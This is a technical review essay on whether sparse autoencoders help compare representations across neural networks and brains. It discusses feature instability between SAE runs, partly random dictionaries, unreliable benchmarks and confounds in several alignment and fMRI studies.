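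Paulo and Belrose paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to find the best one-to-one pairing. The method is the same as for matching neurons one-to-one, except that it adds up cosines between the latents' weights instead of correlations between responses. Comparing weights works here because both SAEs read the same neurons, but it wouldn't work for two different networks. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

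In a layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. For SAEs with 131,000 latents in Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. A researcher who thought either pair of SAEs came from different networks would conclude that those networks shared fewer than half their features.

Most of this doesn't depend on the 0.7 threshold, because the pairs fell into two fairly distinct groups, close matches and poor ones. Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So they aren't all noise, and a single SAE misses patterns that another one finds.

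The problem is worse with some settings than others. The shared fraction fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or allowed more to be active, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a penalty on activity agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% in common. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar dependence on sparsity. With 64 or 128 active latents, stability rose during training, but with 256 it stayed near zero throughout. Longon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use TopK SAEs, which are thus among the less stable kinds.

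The instability may be less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable latents cluster in low-dimensional regions of activation space, and that these regions recur across runs. Each SAE learns different directions within the same region. Individually, the unstable latents also had little effect on what the network does. If this is the usual cause of instability, it should lower matching scores, which need individual latents to correspond, more than regression scores, which can recombine latents.

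Researchers could also drop the unstable latents before comparing systems. According to *Neighbor Crowding*, this doesn't require a second run, because six statistics from one run predict stability with an AUROC of 0.869, meaning a randomly chosen stable latent ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time. Firing frequency alone gives 0.610. However, the comparison would then measure only how many of the easily found features two systems share.

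Training SAEs from the same random seed can also unintentionally hide instability. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this partly explains an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on synthetic data much more compressed than in the toy experiments described earlier. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They compared four designs: TopK; BatchTopK; JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

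| Feature frequencies | Variance explained | Features recovered by TopK | Features recovered by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | about 0.67 for the other three | 99.9% | almost none |
| From very rare to common | about 0.71 | 43% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK learned directions with a cosine above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features, yet it explained two thirds of the variance. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions accounts for about 12% of any activation's squared length, so 20 well-chosen directions can account for most of it, whatever the features are.

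The compression was heavy enough to make decoding hard even with a perfect dictionary. According to the formula from Amelunxen and colleagues, $\ell_1$ minimisation would need about 135 neurons, or about 117 if it used the fact that these features are never negative. But TopK found nearly all the directions from the same kind of data, so a lack of information doesn't explain the other three designs' poorer results. The main experiments that favour comparing features also use TopK, so 43% is a fairer figure for them than 7–9%.

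The second row of the table is more realistic, and it is a problem for TopK as well. All four designs mainly recovered the most frequent features. If the recovered 8% were exactly the most frequent, they would account for about 55% of all firings, which helps explain how a dictionary can miss most features and still rebuild activations well. This preference for frequent features also weakens a main argument for extraction, because RSA and linear CKA are biased towards dominant features, and an SAE that recovers only those features can't correct the bias.

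Korznikov and colleagues then studied real language models, where they couldn't count recovered features. Instead, they trained SAEs with one part kept at or near its random starting values and checked whether standard tests could distinguish them from ordinary SAEs. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed. In a second, they could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. In a third, the encoder weights stayed fixed.

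Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on one fixed SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one of the models that Korznikov and colleagues used, and calculated how far apart two scores must be to rule out noise in the test as the cause. This threshold provides a way to judge the gaps.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
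| Interpretability: can a language model predict firing from a description? | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.016 |
| Probing: can a single latent identify a concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.035 |
| Causal editing: can changing latents change one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.004 |

Two gaps favour full training, but only the interpretability gap is larger than the noise. Even that comparison is uncertain, because Korznikov and colleagues ran it once, on 200 latents per SAE. The thresholds also omit variation between training runs. When Chanin trained four similar SAE designs from three random starts each, a different design scored best on the single-latent probing test for each start.

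The results don't show that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones. The closest competitor was usually the soft version, whose directions can still move considerably. A direction that starts at a right angle to a feature can turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's activation space have a cosine of around 0.02. With fully fixed directions, the explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58, and the causal editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

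Chanin's audit suggests that the tests are part of the problem. On synthetic data with a known dictionary, probes that could use 16 latents were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probing test therefore couldn't separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones. The interpretability test might be better or worse, but Chanin couldn't check it this way because it requires real text.

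The partly random SAE, with fixed random directions and a trained encoder, would be a useful baseline for comparisons between systems. It would be harder for a fully trained SAE to outperform than the control Longon and colleagues used, an SAE with random starting weights. If the partly random SAE raised an alignment score as much as a fully trained one did, the gain would come from having many sparse variables to match, not from having found the features.

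### Structure that comes from the inputs

Untrained networks can also produce orderly latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that automated interpretability scores fail to separate trained language models from ones with random weights. One likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity. An SAE can then learn a latent that fires on a single common word, and such a latent is easy to describe.

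This would raise the scores between unrelated systems. If 30% of the latents in each dictionary only marked common words, two otherwise unrelated networks would have a matching score of about 0.3. The score would be correct in a sense, because both networks do represent which word they received. But it wouldn't measure what they learned, which is what most researchers who compare networks want to know.

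Alignment scores don't necessarily fail where interpretability scores do. Lan and colleagues found very few matching latents between a trained Pythia model and a randomised one, although they had trained the SAEs for this comparison on little text. Comparing two untrained networks would be a more direct control, since any agreement would have to come from the inputs and the architecture.

Zhou and Klindt have some evidence that doesn't rely on SAEs. They scored individual neurons in four image networks for interpretability, then looked for each neuron's best match in another network. In all twelve directed comparisons, more interpretable neurons tended to have better matches. The pattern was weaker in language models, and in recordings from two macaques it was too weak to distinguish from chance. So at least in image networks, some of the agreement on interpretable variables doesn't depend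 on an extractor, though the inputs could still be responsible for part of it.

Each way in which an extractor can mislead calls for a different control:

| Problem | Effect on the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Latents differ between training runs | Too low, even for identical systems | Two dictionaries on one network |
| Both SAEs start from the same weights | Possibly too high for layers or versions of one network | Different random seeds |
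| Splitting and absorption | Usually too low for shared features | Several dictionary sizes |
| Rare features go missing | Mostly reflects frequent features | Synthetic data with realistic frequencies |
| Latents reflect the inputs | Too high, even for unrelated systems | Dictionaries on untrained networks |

The first control can also correct the score. Let $s_{ab}$ be the matching score between systems $a$ and $b$, and let $s_{aa}$ and $s_{bb}$ be the scores between two separately trained dictionaries on the same system. If each latent's error is independent of the others, imperfect extraction shrinks all three scores in the same way, and for two equally large sets of features the overlap is about

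$$u\approx\frac{s_{ab}}{\sqrt{s_{aa}\,s_{bb}}}$$

Suppose system $a$ scores 0.57 with itself, $b$ scores 0.50 with itself, and the two score 0.40 with each other. The estimated overlap is 0.75, nearly twice the raw score.

The correction fails if the errors aren't independent. Two SAEs trained on one network may absorb the same features every time, because the objective rewards absorption. They would then agree closely, and the correction would leave the error in place. The untrained network has a similar weakness as a control. Training may remove some of the word-by-word patterns that a random network passes on, so subtracting the untrained score could remove too much.

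## Does extraction help in trained networks and brains?

In trained networks, extraction raises most alignment scores but lowers some. Researchers can't check a higher score against a correct value, as they could with synthetic data. They can only ask whether the score changed as superposition predicts, and whether something else could have caused the same change. Several other explanations are usually possible, because SAE latents are a nonlinear function of the activations, usually outnumber the neurons, and have a different scale.

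### Image networks that differ only in their random start

After their toy experiments, Longon and colleagues compared pairs of full-size networks that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. Each pair consisted of either two ResNet50s or two ViT-B/16 vision transformers, trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The researchers trained one TopK SAE on a middle layer and another on a deep layer of each network. They then computed soft-matching scores on 50,000 images that neither the networks nor the SAEs had seen in training.

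In the vision transformer, replacing neurons with latents raised the score in both layers, especially the deep one. In ResNet50, it raised the score in the deep layer but lowered it in the middle layer. Longon and colleagues think that deeper layers hold more complex and sparser features, which are better suited to superposition. The features in ResNet50's middle layer may already be well separated, in which case an SAE would only add errors.

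This is plausible, but the designs of the two networks suggest other explanations. ResNet50's middle layer has 128 neurons at each image position and its deep layer has 512, so the layers differ in width as well as depth. Extraction also lowered the matching score in the toy experiments, but only in the smallest network.

The vision transformer's gains may have little to do with superposition. Longon and colleagues recorded the output of a block that feeds the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on each of the block's 768 outputs separately, so there is little reason to expect the network's features to align with individual outputs. Two such networks could each have features at right angles to one another and differ mainly by a rotation. A rotation lowers matching scores, and a good SAE can undo it. We should therefore expect a gain in the vision transformer even if it had no superposition.

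Regression is a better test because rotations don't affect it. Longon and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and reported the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Predicting one network's neurons from the other's latents generally worked better than predicting them from the other's neurons. Predicting latents from latents worked worse in all the full-size networks. Longon and colleagues attribute this to the errors of two imperfect SAEs adding up, as they did for the toy models.

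### What a nonlinear predictor gains anyway

An SAE computes its latents from the neurons, so the latents can't contain information that the neurons lack. If regression works better from the latents than from the neurons, the SAE's nonlinear step or its rescaling must have made the information easier for a linear map to use. Recovering sparse features from a compressed code requires a nonlinear step, but so does capturing many other relations between two networks.

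Suppose one network has a neuron whose activation $x$ follows a bell curve around zero, and another has a neuron that outputs $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Their correlation is 0.86. An SAE on the first network could learn one latent for the positive part of $x$ and another for the negative part. The positive latent would predict the second network's neuron perfectly, raising the score from 0.86 to 1, even though neither network has more features than neurons, unless the two halves of $x$ count as separate features.

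Longon and colleagues again used an SAE with random weights as a control, but it is easy to beat because it keeps only the few largest of many random mixtures and was never trained to preserve the activations. A stronger control would be a small network with as many hidden units as the SAE has latents, trained to reconstruct the same activations without a sparsity limit. If its hidden units predicted the other network as well as the SAE's latents did, the gain wouldn't be evidence of sparse features.

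Testing networks of different widths would also help, because superposition predicts that latents have a larger advantage over neurons in narrower networks, as long as the features remain recoverable. Longon and colleagues tested only one width of each design.

Longon and colleagues also don't report a comparison of two SAEs trained on the same network. Paulo and Belrose found large disagreement between such SAEs, so a low matching score between latents needn't mean that two networks share few features.

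Longon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect how full-size networks arrange their features, and that the SAEs may be constructing new representations instead of separating existing ones. These caveats fit the evidence better than the abstract of the version they published in 2026, which calls removing superposition "necessary" for finding the true alignment.

### DINO and CLIP with jointly trained SAEs

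Liu and colleagues ran a larger comparison on two pretrained image models, DINO and the image half of CLIP. They recorded the residual stream in both models and, in CLIP, also the output of the blocks that feed it. This gave 630 pairs of layers. They ran each regression in both directions, which gave 1,260 results. They used 40,000 ImageNet photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. For each pair they trained new TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and twice as many latents as neurons.

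Liu and colleagues then compared how well a linear map predicts layer $b$'s activations from layer $a$'s activations and from layer $a$'s latents, measuring each by correlation. The latents did better in most cases. They present the results as a scatter plot, without stating how large that majority is or how much the correlation improved on average. They conclude that pretrained networks arrange their features in idiosyncratic ways, and that SAEs partly undo this.

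The trouble is in how they trained the SAEs. For a pair of layers $a$ and $b$, with encoders $E$ and decoders $D$, they minimised

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i,j\in\{a,b\}}\mathrm{MSE}\big(y_i,\;D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}(E_j\,y_j)\big)$$

where MSE is the average squared error. The sum has four terms. Two of them reward the SAEs for rebuilding each layer from its own latents. The other two reward them for rebuilding $b$ from $a$'s latents and $a$ from $b$'s. Training thus teaches $a$'s latents to predict $b$'s activations, which is exactly what the test then measures. The test images are new, so this isn't a case of memorising the answers. But the raw activations of $a$ had no such training.

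In effect, the experiment compares a linear map, which predicts $b$ directly from $a$'s $m$ neurons, with a network that first passes those neurons' activations through $2m$ hidden units trained partly to predict $b$. The network has an advantage whenever the relation between $a$ and $b$ isn't linear, whatever the reason.

An extreme case shows how large this advantage can be. Let $x$ vary evenly between −1 and 1, and suppose $a$ has one neuron with activation $x$ and $b$ has one with activation $x^2$. The correlation between them is 0. A joint SAE with enough latents could assign each latent a narrow range of $x$ and reconstruct both neurons almost exactly, so $a$'s latents would predict $b$ almost perfectly. The high score is right in one sense, because $b$'s activation depends on $x$ too. But each system has only one neuron and one feature, so superposition can't explain the gain.

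Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the SAE's reconstruction of $b$'s activations as the target. These reconstructions are linear mixtures of sparse latents by construction, so the theory must apply to them. The latents again did better in most cases. This positive control shows that the gain appears when superposition is present, but it can't show whether the gain disappears without it. The joint training also affects this result.

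Liu and colleagues could easily remove the confound by dropping the two cross terms from the loss, or by training each SAE on one layer alone, as they did in their synthetic experiments. Nobody knows how much of the gain would remain. The effect of training with cross terms may not be small. In Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' experiments with SPARC, training to reconstruct one model's activations from another's latents made the latents noticeably more similar, even when they were selected separately for each model.

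There are 630 ways to choose two recordings from 36, so the 630 pairs could come from one recording of each of DINO's 12 layers and two of each of CLIP's 12 layers. If so, 342 of the pairs compare two recordings from the same network, and only 288 compare DINO with CLIP. Recordings from the same network are poor examples of independent arrangements, because its layers share a residual stream.

The experiments in the June 2026 version cover only vision encoders, as stated in its limitations section, although its abstract says the result also holds for SAEs on language models. For the pretrained models, this version has no control with random SAE weights and no comparison with separately trained SAEs.

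### Near and distant neighbours

Bangachev and colleagues avoided joint training by giving each model its own SAE. They compared 30 representations from language models, text-embedding models, image models, and models trained on images with captions. The inputs came from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, so an image model could process a photograph while a language model processed its caption. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 32 active for text models, 64 for models that combine images and text, and 128 for image models. The researchers discarded latents that fired on more than 10% of the inputs or on fewer than 0.001%.

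Bangachev and colleagues' main score is the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours. For each of 1,000 inputs, they found the 10 most similar inputs according to each model and calculated what share the two models had in common. They averaged the score over ten random samples of 1,000 inputs. Unrelated models would score about 1%.

Replacing activations with latents raised this overlap for most pairs, especially when one model worked with images and the other with text. It rose less for pairs of language models, which already agreed closely, and fell slightly for some pairs of the same kind. ViT-MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, was among the models that gained most. Its activations agree unusually poorly with those of other models, but comparing latents instead removed most of this gap. Halving the number of latents did not change the overall pattern.

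Part of the gain may come from centring the activations, which is much simpler than extracting features. Before encoding an input, these SAEs subtract an offset, which training initially sets to the model's average activation. In a separate experiment without SAEs, Bangachev and colleagues subtracted the average activation and rescaled the results to length 1, which raised the agreement for every pair of models. The main comparison uses activations without this correction, so it doesn't separate the benefit of centring from the benefit of extracting features. Comparing latents with centred activations would separate the two.

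When Bangachev and colleagues counted the 100 nearest neighbours instead of 10, extraction consistently lowered the overlap. They explain the drop by arguing that models share only local neighbourhoods, and 100 out of 1,000 inputs is no longer very local. This could explain why agreement on 100 neighbours is limited, but not why the latents agreed less than the activations. If SAEs removed interference that differs between models, they should also have improved agreement about moderately similar inputs.

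The drop may instead be a side effect of sparsity. If all 16,384 latents were equally common and independent, two unrelated captions with 32 active latents each would share only 0.06 latents on average. Most pairs would share none and have a similarity of exactly zero, so the ranking of the more distant neighbours would be arbitrary. Real latents are less evenly spread, but a sparse code can still make close neighbours clearer while losing the finer differences between distant ones.

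Sparsity also makes it hard to use CKA on latents. Bangachev and colleagues computed CKA and SVCCA scores for their sparse codes but chose not to interpret them, because SAE training makes the codes non-negative and sparse, and both properties impose a strong geometric bias whatever the model represents. For example, non-negative codes all lie in the same corner of the space.

Linear CKA removes a common offset by centring the columns, but sparsity still inflates the score. Different inputs share few latents, so each input's similarity to itself dominates both similarity tables. By the earlier formula for chance agreement, $m/(m+N+1)$, two unrelated codes with 16,384 equally common latents would have a CKA of about 0.94 on 1,000 inputs. Unequal frequencies reduce the effective number of latents and therefore the chance agreement, which can still be large. Applying CKA to latents therefore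 requires far more inputs than latents, or a version of CKA that corrects for small samples.

Bangachev and colleagues also tested whether the latents of different models correspond at all. They found the one-to-one pairing of two models' latents with the highest overall similarity, then did the same after shuffling the inputs of one model. The similarity was thousands of standard deviations higher with the real inputs than with the shuffled ones, so the search over pairings alone can't explain the match. The size of this gap doesn't show how many features the models share, because with enough inputs even a weak relation can be many standard deviations from chance.

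### Predicting brain scans

The same questions arise when the second system is a brain. Longon and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people looked at thousands of photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. They analysed data from the four people who each saw 10,000 photographs three times, and averaged the three responses to each photograph. Their target was the high-level ventral stream, a large part of the visual cortex involved in recognising objects, which covers 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person.

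Longon and colleagues used ridge regression to predict voxel responses from the neurons in a deep layer of a network or from the latents of an SAE trained on that layer. Using latents instead of neurons raised the correlation between predicted and measured responses by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. These figures are for one person, but they found highly consistent patterns in the other three. The gains are relative, so a correlation of 0.40 would rise to about 0.46 with ResNet50 and 0.41 with the vision transformer.

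Longon and colleagues extracted features only from the network because regression doesn't require decomposing the brain responses it predicts, and because brain data are scarce. They had responses to 10,000 photographs per person, while ImageNet's training set has over a million images.

This limits what the result can reveal about brains. Each voxel is a cube 1.8 mm wide, so it would mix many features even if every neuron inside it responded to just one. Better predictions from latents can support the idea that the network has features in superposition, but they can't show that the brain does. Longon and colleagues say it is uncertain whether brains use superposition at all.

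They also divided the correlations by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the score a perfect model could reach given the noise in the scans. With a ceiling of 0.60, for example, a raw correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.67, and the improved correlation of 0.46 becomes 0.77. Both grow by the same factor, so the percentage gain doesn't change. Because they used one average ceiling per person, the corrected scores can't show how close the predictions came to the limit in any particular voxel.

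The gain could also come from ridge regression, which shrinks the contribution of low-variance directions more than that of high-variance ones. If the penalty is 0.1 on the same scale as the variances, a direction with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, while one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%. An SAE may give a weak but useful feature a larger scale, so that the penalty shrinks it less. A linear rescaling of the neurons could have the same effect. Repeating the regression on neural activations rescaled to have equal variance in every direction would test this.

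The SAE is also trained on many more images than the regression. It learns from ImageNet which patterns of activity tend to occur in the network, and this could help a regression fitted to only a few thousand brain responses. That is a good reason to use SAEs for prediction, but other methods that learn from unlabelled images could offer the same benefit without recovering the network's features.

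*Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) presents a method that describes images as combinations of prototypes, such as close-up faces or sports scenes. It reports that this method predicts fMRI responses better than an SAE trained on features from DINOv3, an image model. The SAE captured the preferences of some brain regions only roughly. For the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes, its most heavily weighted latents mostly picked out outdoor scenes. The developers of the prototype method made this comparison themselves, so it needs independent confirmation. Still, if better brain prediction were a sign of having found the true features, this result would favor prototypes over SAE latents.

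### Matching single latents with single voxels

In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) matched each voxel to the single most similar SAE unit, without using regression. They trained SAEs on every layer of six image models, with 16 times as many units as neurons, and compared the units with all eight people's scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They measured similarity as the cosine between standardised responses, which is the same as a correlation.

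The highest correlation between any unit and any voxel was 0.76. The average over voxels, taking the best unit from any model or layer, was 0.24. Searching through so many units explains only a little of this, because across 9,000 images even the best of a million unrelated units would have a correlation of only about 0.06. Many units also had plausible preferences, such as faces for units that matched voxels in a face-selective region.

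However, these results don't show that extraction uncovers hidden agreement, because Mao and colleagues took the units' values before the SAE's nonlinear step. At that point, each unit is just a weighted sum of neurons plus a constant. Training has set those weights, but the SAE hasn't yet separated any features that share neurons. An optimal linear map from the same layer must match each voxel at least as well as any of these units does on the same images, since its weights can take any values. Their table of similarities also omits raw neurons, so it can't show whether SAE units match voxels better than neurons do.

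Mao and colleagues compared the units with a separately trained predictor of brain responses. The predictor averaged 0.34, and they suggest it probably succeeded because of the similarity they found between single units and voxels. But for CLIP's ResNet50, the single units scored 0.23 and the predictor scored 0.19. This suggests that the predictor was a weak baseline, or that picking the best unit from any layer gave the units an advantage.

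They also used RSA to compare the directions of the matched units with the weights of the trained predictor, which ranked the models very differently. SAM, a model that outlines objects in images, had the lowest average match with individual voxels but the second-highest RSA score. CLIP's vision transformer had the highest average match of any single model but the lowest RSA score. So the choice of comparison matters at least as much after extraction as before.

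### Decomposing the brain data

SAEs can be trained on brain scans, despite the shortage of data. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) decomposed the responses of each brain region in the Natural Scenes Dataset into patterns of voxel activity. It compared SAEs with three older methods: principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and independent component analysis (ICA). The baseline treated each voxel as its own pattern.

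To interpret the patterns, they compiled a list of about 1,300 visual concepts and had a vision-language model label which ones appear in each image. For each pattern, they then scored each concept by how often it appeared in the images that activated the pattern most strongly, with a correction for rare concepts. The table shows how many concepts had at least one pattern with a score above 0.5, averaged over eight people.

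| Method | Measured scans only | With predicted scans added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 |

On measured scans alone, SAEs found more than twice as many concepts as any other method. A concept counts as found if at least one pattern matches it, so methods with more patterns have more chances to find it. This probably gives SAEs an advantage over PCA and ICA, but it is less likely to explain their lead over single voxels, because each person has about 40,000 voxels.

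The second column includes predicted responses to about 120,000 images that nobody saw in the scanner. These predictions helped every method and brought ICA almost level with the SAE. This suggests that a lack of data limits the decomposition of brain activity, as Longon and colleagues assumed. But predicted scans would be a poor basis for comparing brains with networks, because they come from a trained image-to-fMRI model. Some features in the resulting dictionary might belong to that model instead of the brain, and could partly explain any match with an image network.

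Wasserman and colleagues also checked whether the same concepts appear in different people. Across nine brain regions, pairs of people shared 67% to 84% of concepts, but this was significantly above the null baseline in only two regions. All eight people shared fewer concepts, 35% to 61%, though the overlap was significant in six regions. The high raw percentages therefore make the decomposition look more informative about shared features than it is.

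This study measures how interpretable the patterns are, not how closely they match a network. It doesn't test whether extracting features from both the brain and the network would improve their alignment. It might not, since using latents for both networks made regression worse in the experiments with two networks.

The next table brings together the effects on alignment scores and the main controls and checks behind them.

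| Comparison | Where extraction raised the score | Where it lowered the score | Controls and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with different random starts (Longon and colleagues) | Matching in deep layers and in the vision transformer's middle layer; regression from latents to neurons, in general | Matching in ResNet50's middle layer; regression from latents to latents | SAE with random weights |
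| DINO and CLIP layers (Liu and colleagues) | Regression from latents to activations, in most cases | A minority of cases | Reconstructed activations as targets; none for joint training |
| 30 representations of images and text (Bangachev and colleagues) | Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours, for most pairs | Overlap of the 100 nearest neighbours | Half as many latents; shuffled inputs for the pairing of latents |
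| Networks and fMRI (Longon and colleagues) | Regression from latents to voxels, by 13.9% and 3.5% | None reported | Three more people |
| Single SAE units and voxels (Mao and colleagues) | Unknown, as the table of results omits raw neurons | Unknown | Trained predictor of brain responses |
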